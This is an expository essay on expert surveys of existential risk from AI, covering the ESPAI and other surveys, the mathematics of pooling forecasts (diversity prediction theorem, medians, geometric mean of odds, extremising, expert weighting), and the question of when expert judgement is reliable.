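# Expert Surveys on Existential Risk from AI: Accuracy and Effects on Researchers

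## The claim, and what is needed to judge it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. No such event has happened, so there are no past cases to count, and no quantitative model of the risk is widely trusted. People who study the subject have instead often run expert surveys, which ask people with recognised knowledge of a field a set of questions and report their answers together. One series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), began in 2016, and Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led it four times. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method, Grace reports that 2,778 researchers answered the 2023 round. Their median estimate (the middle answer when all are ranked) of the chance of an outcome on the scale of extinction was 5% on three wordings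 of the question and 10% on a fourth.

Supporters of surveying experts on existential risk from AI make two claims. The first is that pooled expert opinion is more accurate than what people believed before, even if nobody has learned anything new about the world. The second is about engagement, which means what researchers do about a concern, from reading about it to changing their work. Supporters claim that AI researchers will take the risk more seriously when they hear what respected colleagues think.

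Either claim could be true without the other. If the pooled figure is very close to the true chance but the organisers publish it only in a technical appendix, the few people who read it will have a better estimate, and the field will carry on as before. If the figure is much too high because worried researchers were more likely to respond, and newspapers print it next to famous names, researchers may start reading about safety because of a wrong number. An accurate figure could even reduce engagement, because if researchers already fear the worst and the figure is lower, publishing it ought to calm them.

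The claims also need different evidence. To test accuracy, a study has to record what people believed beforehand and the pooled answer, then compare both with what happened. To test engagement, a study has to compare researchers who heard their colleagues' opinions with similar researchers who did not, and see what each group went on to read, say or work on. That comparison doesn't depend on whether the forecast came true.

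### Accuracy without new information

A survey can improve beliefs about AI even though it involves no new observations except of the respondents' opinions, because knowledge about AI is scattered. One researcher knows how fast the cost of training large models has been falling, another has watched a particular safety method fail, and a third knows how companies decide when to release a product. Each gives an estimate that reflects what they know. A civil servant who knew none of these things gets some benefit from all of them by reading the pooled estimate.

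The experts can gain in the same way, because each knows little of what the others know. How much anyone gains depends on how the errors in the individual answers combine. If none of the experts knows anything relevant to extinction, readers can't learn anything about it from a survey. Even if the experts do know something, any mistake they all make also reaches the reader.

### What is true, what experts believe, and what is respectable

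People use the same survey to answer three different questions: what is true, what experts believe, and whether a serious researcher can voice a concern without embarrassment. Many disputes over surveys come from confusing these questions.

The 5% median can be read as the chance of catastrophe only if AI researchers' beliefs are accurate on a matter none of them has ever observed. Treating it as a report of what AI researchers believe requires much weaker assumptions, namely that the respondents resemble the people who did not answer and that they understood the question. The Forecasting Research Institute describes its own recurring survey as a report of beliefs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) sets out to map what experts and the public believe about AI's future, and why.

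A survey can show that concern about AI risk is respectable among experts without estimating the probability of catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks ("P(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability of catastrophe). Someone who puts that probability at one in a thousand can agree, and so can someone who puts it at one in two, so the result is nearly useless as an estimate of the risk. But it may be more useful than any estimate to a young researcher who wonders whether colleagues will laugh at such concerns.

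The accuracy claim is about what is true, while the engagement claim depends mostly on respectability. Both need an accurate record of what experts believe, so a badly skewed sample would weaken both.

### Why people have asked

Alexander Kruel, who wrote as XiXiDu on the community blog LessWrong, began emailing questions to AI researchers in 2011. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces his template. Kruel addressed each recipient as "a noted expert", said he held no academic post, and asked permission to publish the answers in order to estimate how academics saw the risks. He asked by what year human-level AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and how likely self-modifying AI without a proof of safety would be to cause human extinction within a century. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, 37 experts took part, and most appear to have found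 extinction implausible.

In the introduction to *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011), an interview with a prominent AI researcher, Kruel said that the emails were meant to "raise and estimate" academic awareness of the risks. He wanted to measure what academics believed and to engage them, not to find out how large the risk is. One reader still objected that AI experts had been wrong for decades and that taxi drivers would probably predict better. Another, jmmcd, replied that this was "an attitudes survey, not a fact-finding mission," meant to learn whether mainstream academics think AI is an existential risk.

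That answer meets the taxi-driver objection, but it gives up the accuracy claim and doesn't support the claim about engagement. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman warned that unsolicited emails from laymen, with room for only the shortest explanation, could sour researchers on the topic and make them less willing to hear a fuller case later. The results could also put researchers off. If most of the experts find extinction implausible, other researchers who read a faithful report of their attitudes could conclude that the worry is not respectable. The evidence on the other side is one anecdote from Kruel, who mentioned being in contact with a professor who called the matter important and planned to research it.

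Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, later had the opposite worry about the ESPAI. He declined to take part after reading the questions, and argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking them in this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. If he is right, a survey could raise concern whether or not the threat is real.

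A more detailed argument took place in August 2020, in the comments under *Crucial questions for longtermists* (2020), a list of open problems for people who prioritise the long-run future. A reader had proposed surveying thoughtful longtermists on some of the questions. Max Daniel had already run similar internal surveys at two research organisations, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and had come away sceptical. It was hard to decide what to ask, and people read the same question differently and disagreed widely. Many seemed to have no stable number in mind and to make one up on the spot. Daniel doubted that this showed a defect in their underlying judgement, since carpenters might give poor answers to strange questions about tables and still build excellent ones. But Daniel thought that surveying more people would do roughly nothing for the accuracy of existential-risk estimates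 and might do harm, and suggested instead having people research a specific question for a long time and then asking them.

Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, replied. Aird had built a public spreadsheet of existential-risk estimates, as CSER's *Key concepts* records. Aird argued that collecting expert opinion is useful because it can help other people choose what to work on. Most relevant experts are fairly confident that some existential risks, such as those from AI, are substantially more likely than others, such as asteroids, but most of the public and many policymakers do not know that experts think so. Aird saw much less value in refining the experts' own estimates, because further work would rarely change them by more than a factor of two, and a person's options often differ by more than that in other respects, such as how tractable the problem is.

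Daniel agreed that this was roughly right, and admitted not having thought about wider audiences. Daniel thought it made no practical difference whether the risk from AI this century is 8% or 10%. A project that rightly lowered most people's estimates to 0.1% would be very valuable, but Daniel did not believe any such project existed.

The two agreed on an accuracy claim that is narrower than the usual one and easier to defend. The gain goes mainly to outsiders, and much of it comes from the *order* of the risks, which can be right even when every number is wrong. Daniel's complaint about invented answers still applies to anyone who wants the number itself. But the complaint rests on surveys that Daniel never published, so nobody else can check how bad the answers were.

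Grace, writing for AI Impacts in October 2025, concedes that the answers are rough estimates and probably not a reliable forecast. They vary so much that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average, although the group's pooled judgement may or may not be accurate. Grace still gives two reasons to survey experts. The first is that the answers show that some people who work in AI worry about existential risk, which is a case for investigating the concern seriously. People have often assumed that nobody in the field worries about it, which would be reassuring if it were true. The second is that governments already rely on guesses about the size of a technology's benefits and harms when they decide whether to rush or regulate it, and the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

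Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute makes a similar point in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says people at congressional hearings and workshops on AI assume the risk is large enough to matter, but hardly anyone states the belief they start from. Karger wanted people to make those beliefs explicit.

Grace's argument about worried researchers works even if their forecasts are poor, since it needs only a truthful report of what they believe. But recent news has made part of it less relevant. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that leading figures in the field had publicly supported that warning. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a new survey in which more than half of the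 AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Few people who follow the news can still think that nobody in the field is worried, so another survey has less to add on this point. The argument from policy has not been weakened in the same way, but it includes a claim about accuracy ("often better") that needs its own evidence.

Another motive, which gets less attention, is to improve the beliefs of the people running the survey. Grace (2017), in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, explained that people worried about AI risk did not really know why machine-learning researchers disagreed with them. The survey therefore asked how far such worries came from misunderstandings of AI research, and which misunderstandings mattered most.

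### Some basic terms

A *subjective probability* is a number a person gives for how strongly they expect something, without a record of past cases to base it on. Someone who says 1% expects the event about as much as drawing the only black ball from a bag of a hundred. Among the answers to Kruel that AI Impacts lists, Peter Gacs put the chance of extinction from badly designed AI near 1%, and Pat Hayes put it at zero. Pei Wang thought it made little sense to talk about probability here.

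The *median* is the middle answer, and the *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by their number. If five experts say 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%, because the one high answer raises the mean but not the median. The real data are similar. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered one of the ESPAI's 2023 questions gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and a journalist could truthfully print either figure.

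Forecasters have good *calibration* if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The forecaster who always says "30%" scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 on a wet day and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 on a dry one, averaging 0.21 over the 100 days. A rival who says "90%" before every wet day and "10%" before every dry one scores 0.01. The rival is less well calibrated, since rain follows every "90%", but far more accurate.

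A *domain expert* is chosen for knowledge of the subject, and a *superforecaster* for a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. A professor of machine learning who has never had a prediction scored is still a domain expert, and an accountant with excellent Brier scores on elections and oil prices may be a superforecaster. Neither qualification shows that someone can judge the chance of human extinction. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger said he wanted to report the views of experts and of accurate forecasters separately, and allowed that "they might both be wrong".

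## Why averaging opinions can improve accuracy without new information

Averaging helps when people's errors go in different directions and partly cancel. If one person guesses a distance 300 km too long and another guesses it 100 km too short, they miss by 200 km on average, but the mean of their guesses is only 100 km too long, even though neither has learned anything new. *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* reports a test of this on readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Nearly 7,000 people guessed a distance whose true value was 2,486 km, and the typical error was 918 km. Grouping readers in pairs and averaging each pair's guesses reduced the typical error to 714 km.

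Averaging probability estimates of AI risk can cancel out errors, just as it can with estimates of distance, and a few lines of algebra give the exact gain in accuracy.

### The error identity

Suppose n experts each give a probability pᵢ. Let m be the mean of their answers and y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Each expert's miss is the expert's distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the outcome:

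pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(pᵢ − y)² = (pᵢ − m)² + 2(pᵢ − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Now average this over all the experts. The middle term disappears, because the distances above the mean exactly balance the distances below it. Rearranging the rest gives

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − variance of their answers

where the variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. Scott Page of the University of Michigan calls this the diversity prediction theorem. A variance can't be negative, so the mean never has a larger squared error than the average member, and it has a smaller one whenever any two experts disagree.

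If two experts give an event a 1% and a 50% chance and it does not happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.25, which average 0.125. The pooled forecast of 25.5% scores 0.065. The improvement of 0.060 equals the variance of the two forecasts, since each is 24.5 percentage points from the mean and 0.245² is 0.060. If the event does happen, the experts score 0.980 and 0.25, which average 0.615, and the pooled forecast scores 0.555, again an improvement of 0.060.

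The gain is the same whether or not extinction occurs, because the variance depends only on the answers. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, used this property to measure how much committees of neural networks disagreed on data without known correct answers. Similarly, the organisers of a survey on extinction can calculate, as soon as the answers come in, how much the group's average Brier score would improve if every expert adopted the mean, but not how large the remaining error would be.

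In this narrow sense, a group can become more accurate without learning anything about the world. In the example, the pool scores better than the average member but worse than the better expert, whichever way the event turns out. It can also score worse than a forecast from outside the group, such as a base rate (the share of similar past cases in which the event happened), a careful model, or another person's estimate. A civil servant who already believed 2% would score 0.0004 if the event did not happen, and would do far worse after adopting the experts' 25.5%. Whether pooled expert opinion improves on what the public or policymakers believed before is therefore a factual question that we can't answer from the identity.

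In *The Error of Crowds*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) objected to using the identity as an argument for deferring to the group. He pointed out that it would hold just as well if someone weighed the experts and treated their weights in pounds as forecasts of the oil price. The identity also depends on squaring the errors. Suppose two guesses are too high by 1 and by 9, and the penalty is the square root of the error. The penalties are then 1 and 3, which average 2, but the mean guess is too high by 5 and has a larger penalty of 2.24.

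The second objection has limited force for forecasts. Pettigrew (2023) explains in *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* that the mean beats the average member under any strictly convex penalty, which roughly means that each further step away from the truth adds more to the penalty than the last. Both the Brier score and its main rival, the logarithmic score, have this property. The first objection still holds, because the identity is true of any set of numbers and so is no evidence that the experts know something.

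The political theorist Hélène Landemore argued that one more unit of diversity in a group's predictions reduces its error as much as one more unit of average ability. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, replied that changing one of these quantities can also change the other. Suppose two experts give probabilities of 1% and 3% for an event that does not happen. Their average of 2% has a squared error of 0.0004. If someone who says 61% replaces the second expert, the variance is 900 times as large, but the average rises to 31% and its squared error to 0.096, about 240 times as large. Recruiting people with unusual views therefore makes a survey's average more accurate only if the extra disagreement outweighs the increase in the experts' individual errors.

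### Errors that experts share

Experts on AI read many of the same papers and talk to one another, so some of their errors point the same way. Page gives a formula for the expected squared error of a group's mean that shows what this costs:

bias² + variance/n + ((n − 1)/n) × covariance

Here the bias is the average error of the whole group. The variance now measures how far a single expert's error typically strays from that bias, and the covariance measures how far two experts' errors stray together. Suppose every expert has the same error variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. The covariance is then ρσ², and the last two terms add up to σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With n independent experts they would add up to σ²/n. So n correlated experts are worth

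n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the 2,778 researchers who answered the ESPAI in 2023, a correlation of 0.1 gives 2,778/278.7, or about ten. The first hundred of them would already be worth 9.2, and the other 2,678 would add less than one. No number of further respondents could take the total above 1/ρ, which is ten. At a correlation of 0.3 the whole survey is worth about three independent experts, and at 0.01 about 97.

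Nobody knows how strongly experts' errors are correlated in forecasts of extinction. Measuring this would require the same experts' answers to many similar questions that have since resolved. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) calculated more generally how much a decision-maker can learn from sources whose errors have a joint normal distribution. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, that the upper limit on this number is often remarkably low, and that the value of each further source can fall very quickly.

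Bias is a bigger problem than correlation because averaging doesn't reduce it at all. Suppose each of the 2,778 experts overstates a risk by 4 percentage points on average, and also makes an independent random error of about 15 points. Averaging shrinks the random error to about 0.3 points, but the 4-point overstatement would remain even with a million respondents. A narrow margin of error around a survey's average therefore means that the survey measured average opinion precisely, but that opinion could still be wrong.

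Pooling opinions can reduce error even when the crowd is biased. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed an experiment on sports betting in which the experimenters had deliberately skewed the information given to participants. The participants were biased and their pooled predictions were not very accurate, but the pool still had a smaller expected error than a participant chosen at random. Whether this counts as a success for the crowd depends on whether its predictions are compared with the typical bettor's or with the truth.

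Davis-Stober and colleagues also found that the most useful person to add to a group is one whose errors run opposite to everyone else's. By the formula above, two experts whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 are worth four independent ones. They add that a weighted average is almost always better than relying on the group's best member, unless the organiser can identify that member with certainty. This softens the earlier point that the pool was less accurate than the better expert in the example with 1% and 50%, because nobody could tell beforehand which expert that would be.

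Some researchers have tried to correct for shared information directly. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) asks each judge for a prediction and a guess at the average prediction of the others. The corrected estimate is three times the mean prediction minus twice the mean guess. An expert with private knowledge expects colleagues who lack it to stay closer to the common view, so the gap between the two means indicates whether private knowledge moves predictions up or down. If experts on average predict 10% and expect their colleagues to say 8%, the corrected estimate is 14%. The formula can produce a negative estimate when probabilities are small. For example, if experts on average predict 5% and expect their colleagues to say 8%, the result is minus 1%.

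### Condorcet's jury theorem

Many surveys report what share of experts agree with a statement, which is closer to a vote than to an average. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting a majority. It applies to yes-or-no questions with a correct answer. If voters err independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98% of the time.

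If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. When each is right 40% of the time, for example, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time.

Both conditions are doubtful for existential risk. Most of the experts whom Alexander Kruel interviewed appear to have found extinction from AI implausible. If they judged independently, their majority was strong evidence of safety if each was more likely to be right than wrong, but strong evidence of danger if each was more likely to be wrong. We can't tell which was the case, because there is no record of correct answers to similar questions. Independence fails when many voters take their view from one influential colleague. If all 101 copy that colleague, the majority is right exactly as often as the colleague is.

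### What averaging does in practice

Expert surveys are meant to combine knowledge scattered among many people, but simple averaging does very little of this on questions with known answers.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, studied four years of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They used a statistical model to divide the forecasters' errors into bias, random noise and missing information. For untrained people forecasting 30 days ahead, averaging improved the expected Brier score by a net 0.05. Removing noise improved the score by 0.07, but averaging also added bias and lost information, which worsened it by 0.02. Enlarging the crowd from 5 people to 75 helped only a little more.

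Averaging treats all disagreement as noise, so it loses information when one expert differs from the rest because of something only that expert knows. This loss was largest shortly before the outcome, when news was coming out and attentive forecasters knew things that others had missed. Earlier on, forecasters had less separate information. The longest-range forecasts in this analysis were made about two months ahead, so applying the pattern to the coming century is a guess. If it holds, an average of opinions about extinction is useful mainly because it removes noise.

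Averaging may partly address Max Daniel's complaint about invented answers, because such answers are noisy and averaging removes noise better than other kinds of error. This would help only if the made-up numbers scattered around something that reflects knowledge, and we can't tell from Daniel's unpublished surveys whether they did.

### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

A pooling rule is the formula that turns many answers into one. Suppose five experts give a catastrophe chances of 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 13.2% and the median is 5%. A third common rule, the geometric mean of odds, first converts each probability to odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 10% becomes 1 to 9. It then multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability, which gives about 2.2%. The highest result is six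 times the lowest, although all three rules use the same five answers.

One argument for the mean is that the error identity applies only to it. If the catastrophe happens, the average squared error of this group's members is 0.788, and the squared error of their mean forecast is 0.753. The median (0.903) and the geometric mean of odds (0.956) both do worse than the average member. The ESPAI's well-known 5% is a median, so it isn't guaranteed to do at least as well as the average respondent. The 16.2% mean from one of the 2023 questions has that guarantee, though journalists quote it less.

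Mennen (2021) gives other arguments for the mean in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. Suppose one expert has taken everything into account, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which expert is which. The right estimate is then the mean, since each answer is equally likely to be the informed one. The mean also keeps probabilities consistent. For example, suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%, while the mean gives each event one third.

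Supporters of the geometric mean reply that differences between small numbers barely affect the arithmetic mean. If the lowest of the five answers drops from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the arithmetic mean stays at 13.2%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 2.2% to 0.9%. One commenter on Mennen's post gave the counterexample of a lottery where nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would lead anyone who trusted it to buy many tickets.

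Another commenter replied that a lottery is a case where the reader already knows who is wrong, and that a trimmed median would suit it better than a mean. Mennen's post argues that an extreme probability is not always the better-informed one. Someone who knows nothing special about a coin gives any particular sequence of 20 flips a chance of about one in a million, so anyone who gives one sequence 10% is claiming to know something remarkable about the coin. Likewise, the number alone doesn't show whether an expert who puts extinction at 0.01% has a strong argument for safety or just has no reason to expect anything unusual.

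The geometric mean also fails when anyone answers zero, because that one answer makes the pooled estimate zero even if a thousand other people say 10%. Pat Hayes, for example, told Kruel that the chance of extinction was zero.

The median is the safe choice when some answers are careless or mistaken, because a wild answer counts no more than any other on the same side of the middle. But it discards most of what people said. If the expert at 50% in the example moved to 99%, the median would stay at 5%.

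The median also avoids a distortion that affects the mean near the ends of the scale. An expert whose considered view is 2% can slip upwards by 20 points but downwards by only 2, so random slips raise the average. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe this pull towards 50% and note that it doesn't affect the median. Satopää and colleagues found the distortion in the tournament data, and discarding enough of the highest and lowest answers before averaging almost removed it. For people who don't want to choose how many answers to discard, they recommend stretching the scale near 0% and 100% before averaging, much as using the logarithm of the odds does.

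The choice of averaging rule matters less on short-range questions than the debate over it suggests. Across about 850 resolved questions from the public forecasting site Metaculus, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.138 for the mean, 0.134 for the median and 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the mean's score to 0.122, a bigger gain than switching rules. The geometric mean still scored better than the ordinary mean, which is evidence against Mennen's recommendation for everyday forecasting. It is weaker evidence for questions about extinction, where respondents' estimates differ by factors of a thousand and some are zero.

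### Moving the pool towards 0 or 1

Two experts might both start by giving an event a 50% chance, then find separate pieces of evidence against it. Each piece favours "no" by 3 to 1, so each expert moves to 25%. Someone who knew both pieces would combine them into 9 to 1 evidence against the event and say 10%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds of the two experts' estimates are all 25%.

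This example from Mennen shows why pooled forecasts are often too moderate. Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue more generally that a weighted average doesn't reflect the forecasters' combined information. The usual remedy is extremising, or pushing the pooled forecast further from the middle. One method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. In the example, squaring the experts' odds of 1 to 3 gives 1 to 9, or 10%, which is the correct probability.

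Extremising works here because the two experts have separate evidence. If both had read the same paper, 25% would already be right, and extremising would count the paper twice. Extremising is most justified when experts know different things, but AI researchers may know mostly the same things.

A second difficulty is serious for small probabilities. The pooled estimate should move away from the probability the experts started with, which need not be 50%. If both experts had started at 10% and risen to 25%, their combined evidence would take them to 50%. Doubling the strength of the evidence behind a pooled estimate of 5% for extinction gives about 0.3% if the experts started at 50%, but about 22% if they started at 1%. Nobody has established what the starting point for extinction from AI should be.

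Tests on resolved questions have given mixed results. Satopää and colleagues compared several statistical formulas, and the most accurate was one that extremises from a starting point of 50%. It reduced bias and combined information as well as removing noise. On the Metaculus questions, raising the pooled odds to the power of 2.5 left the Brier score almost unchanged and made the logarithmic score worse. Extremising may be worth trying where organisers can tune it on hundreds of outcomes, but with no outcomes, their own choice of how far to extremise would determine the answer.

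### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

All these rules can treat experts equally. Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge uncertain quantities. *Expert Elicitation* explains that the experts answer both the questions of interest and calibration questions, which come from their own field and have true answers on record. The organiser scores the calibration answers and uses the scores to weight each expert's answers to the questions of interest.

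Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* describes the two scores that together determine an expert's weight. The first measures statistical accuracy. If an expert gives ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time, about nine in ten true values should fall inside them. The second measures how informative the answers are, because an expert can always be accurate by giving uselessly wide ranges. An expert who is confidently wrong therefore gets little weight, and one who is accurate but vague doesn't dominate.

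Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared several ways of producing a single best estimate against a plain average of the experts' medians. Weighting the medians by the experts' performance improved on that baseline by 43%. Combining the experts' full distributions, weighted by performance, and taking the median of the result improved on it by 58%. Combining the full distributions with equal weights still gave a 29% improvement, so part of the gain did not depend on identifying better experts.

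Weighting experts by their performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of 33 professional studies between 2006 and March 2015, but that comparison used the same questions that had set the weights. A fair test needs different questions, which few of the studies could provide because people turn to expert judgement when other data are missing.

Suitable calibration questions are hard to find for existential risk. An organiser could ask AI researchers about benchmark scores or the price of computing, then give more weight to the researchers who answer well. This would improve an estimate of extinction risk only if the same skill carries over, and no expert has a record of predicting anything comparable to extinction. The method is also demanding, as Hanea and Nane say, and a survey of thousands of busy researchers can't easily add a test.

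### How the choices moved the ESPAI timelines

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 ESPAI's questions on timing, but not those on extinction, to see how much such choices matter on real answers about AI. Respondents had given either the probability of a milestone by each of three given years, or the year by which it would reach each of three given probabilities. To turn these answers into a single forecast, an analyst has to draw a curve through each person's three points and then pool the curves.

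The survey asked about full automation in two ways. Some respondents were asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others were asked the same about every *occupation*. The survey paper reported the two results separately, fitted a gamma distribution (a standard two-parameter curve) to each person's answers, and took the mean. Adamczewski pooled the two questions with equal weight, used curves that pass exactly through each person's points, and took the median.

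| Analysis | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, all tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Earlier method, all occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The survey's authors had published 2116 as the middle date for occupations; 2110 is the figure in Adamczewski's comparison.)

Combining the questions about tasks and occupations had a large effect because their middle dates are more than 60 years apart. The new middle date is 26 years later than the old one for tasks and 37 years earlier than the one for occupations. Replacing the mean with the median also had a large effect. For every milestone examined, the median gave later dates at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones, which made the pooled forecast look more confident. The 80% date in the new analysis is earlier than in either of the old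 ones. Adamczewski chose the median for convenience, because it gives the same result whether years or probabilities are pooled, but had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

A gamma distribution can't pass through three arbitrary points, and more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Yet replacing them all barely changed the pooled result. Adamczewski noted that most of the fits were acceptable, but didn't fully understand why the change was so small.

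Because many respondents had answered 0% or 100%, Adamczewski could use the geometric mean of odds only after capping extreme answers. The result depended heavily on the cap. It roughly matched the ordinary mean when answers below 10% were raised to 10% and answers above 90% were lowered to 90%. On the extinction questions, that cap would double the median respondent's answer from 5% to 10%.

Respondents disagreed widely, whichever of these rules is used to combine their answers. The middle half put the chance of full automation by 2048 at anywhere from 1% to 60%. Adamczewski found that answers to the occupations question for 2080 and 2100 split into one group near zero and another near certainty. With such a split, the mean falls between the groups, where there are few answers, and the median can jump from one group to the other if a few respondents change their answers. Adamczewski recommends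 that the survey's charts show this spread and that summaries give two dates instead of one.

Readers have tended to pick one of the survey's two dates for full automation. Adamczewski checked 20 articles citing the survey and found that seven reported such a date. Six of the seven gave only the earlier date, which was for tasks, and the other gave both.

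## Who counts as an expert, and who answers

The pooling rules in the last section take the list of respondents as given, but changing the respondents can change a survey's result more than changing the rule. An organiser who wants an accurate estimate has to find people with reliable judgement on the question, while one who wants to know what a field believes has to hear from all of it, including people who would rather not reply.

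### When expert judgement is reliable

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for skilled intuitive judgement. The situation must contain regular patterns that indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. The two researchers had expected to disagree, because Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. They can detect dangerous infections before blood tests do, because sick infants show early signs and the nurses soon find out which infants were ill. A stock trader has no such signs to learn, since a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict it. An expert's confidence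 is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because wrong intuitions feel the same as right ones.

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts' competence because they had studied different kinds of task. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters had performed well, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts had performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is normal. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than hail.

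Experts have clearly failed at long-range political forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts for about 20 years and analysed more than 82,000 of their predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* explains that the experts rated the likelihood of three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. On long-range questions, these highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think this is because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast.

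In a separate review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins adds that simple formulas that extend the recent past into the future beat the experts. Bryan Caplan, an economist, thinks Tetlock treated the experts more harshly than they deserved. The question format does help a random guesser, who only has to pick from three sensible outcomes that someone else has written. Tetlock also found that "foxes", experts who combine many small ideas and readily change their minds, did better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. This raises a concern about surveys of AI risk, because defending one big idea about the subject is a good way to become a recognised expert on it.

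Forecasting an AI catastrophe meets neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions well. Researchers learn some regular patterns, such as how performance improves as models get larger, because they can train a model and see the result. But nobody has watched AI systems approach an existential catastrophe, so nobody has learned which signs come before one. Researchers' experience could even mislead them, because humanity has survived every AI system released so far, and that would still be true the day before a catastrophe.

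Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but an expert could instead reach an estimate through a careful argument that others can check. Few survey answers are likely to be reached that way. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the journal version of the 2023 ESPAI, estimate that the median respondent spent 16 minutes on the entire survey, which leaves little time for anything but intuition on the extinction questions.

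### Three different skills

Building AI systems, studying AI risk and forecasting are different skills. Someone who trains large models learns why training runs fail, but that doesn't much help them predict whether a company will ignore a warning or a government will step in. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack both forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical influences on AI. Many of the 111 AI experts in the 2025 survey mentioned earlier were also unfamiliar with basic concepts in AI safety.

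Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, treat superior performance that a person can reproduce as a mark of expertise. By that standard, nobody is an expert on whether AI will cause human extinction. People who study AI risk know the arguments and can often spot a bad one, but they have never found out whether a forecast of catastrophe was right. Superforecasters have tested records, but only on short-range questions.

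These groups give different answers even to the same question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues list the medians:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
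| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

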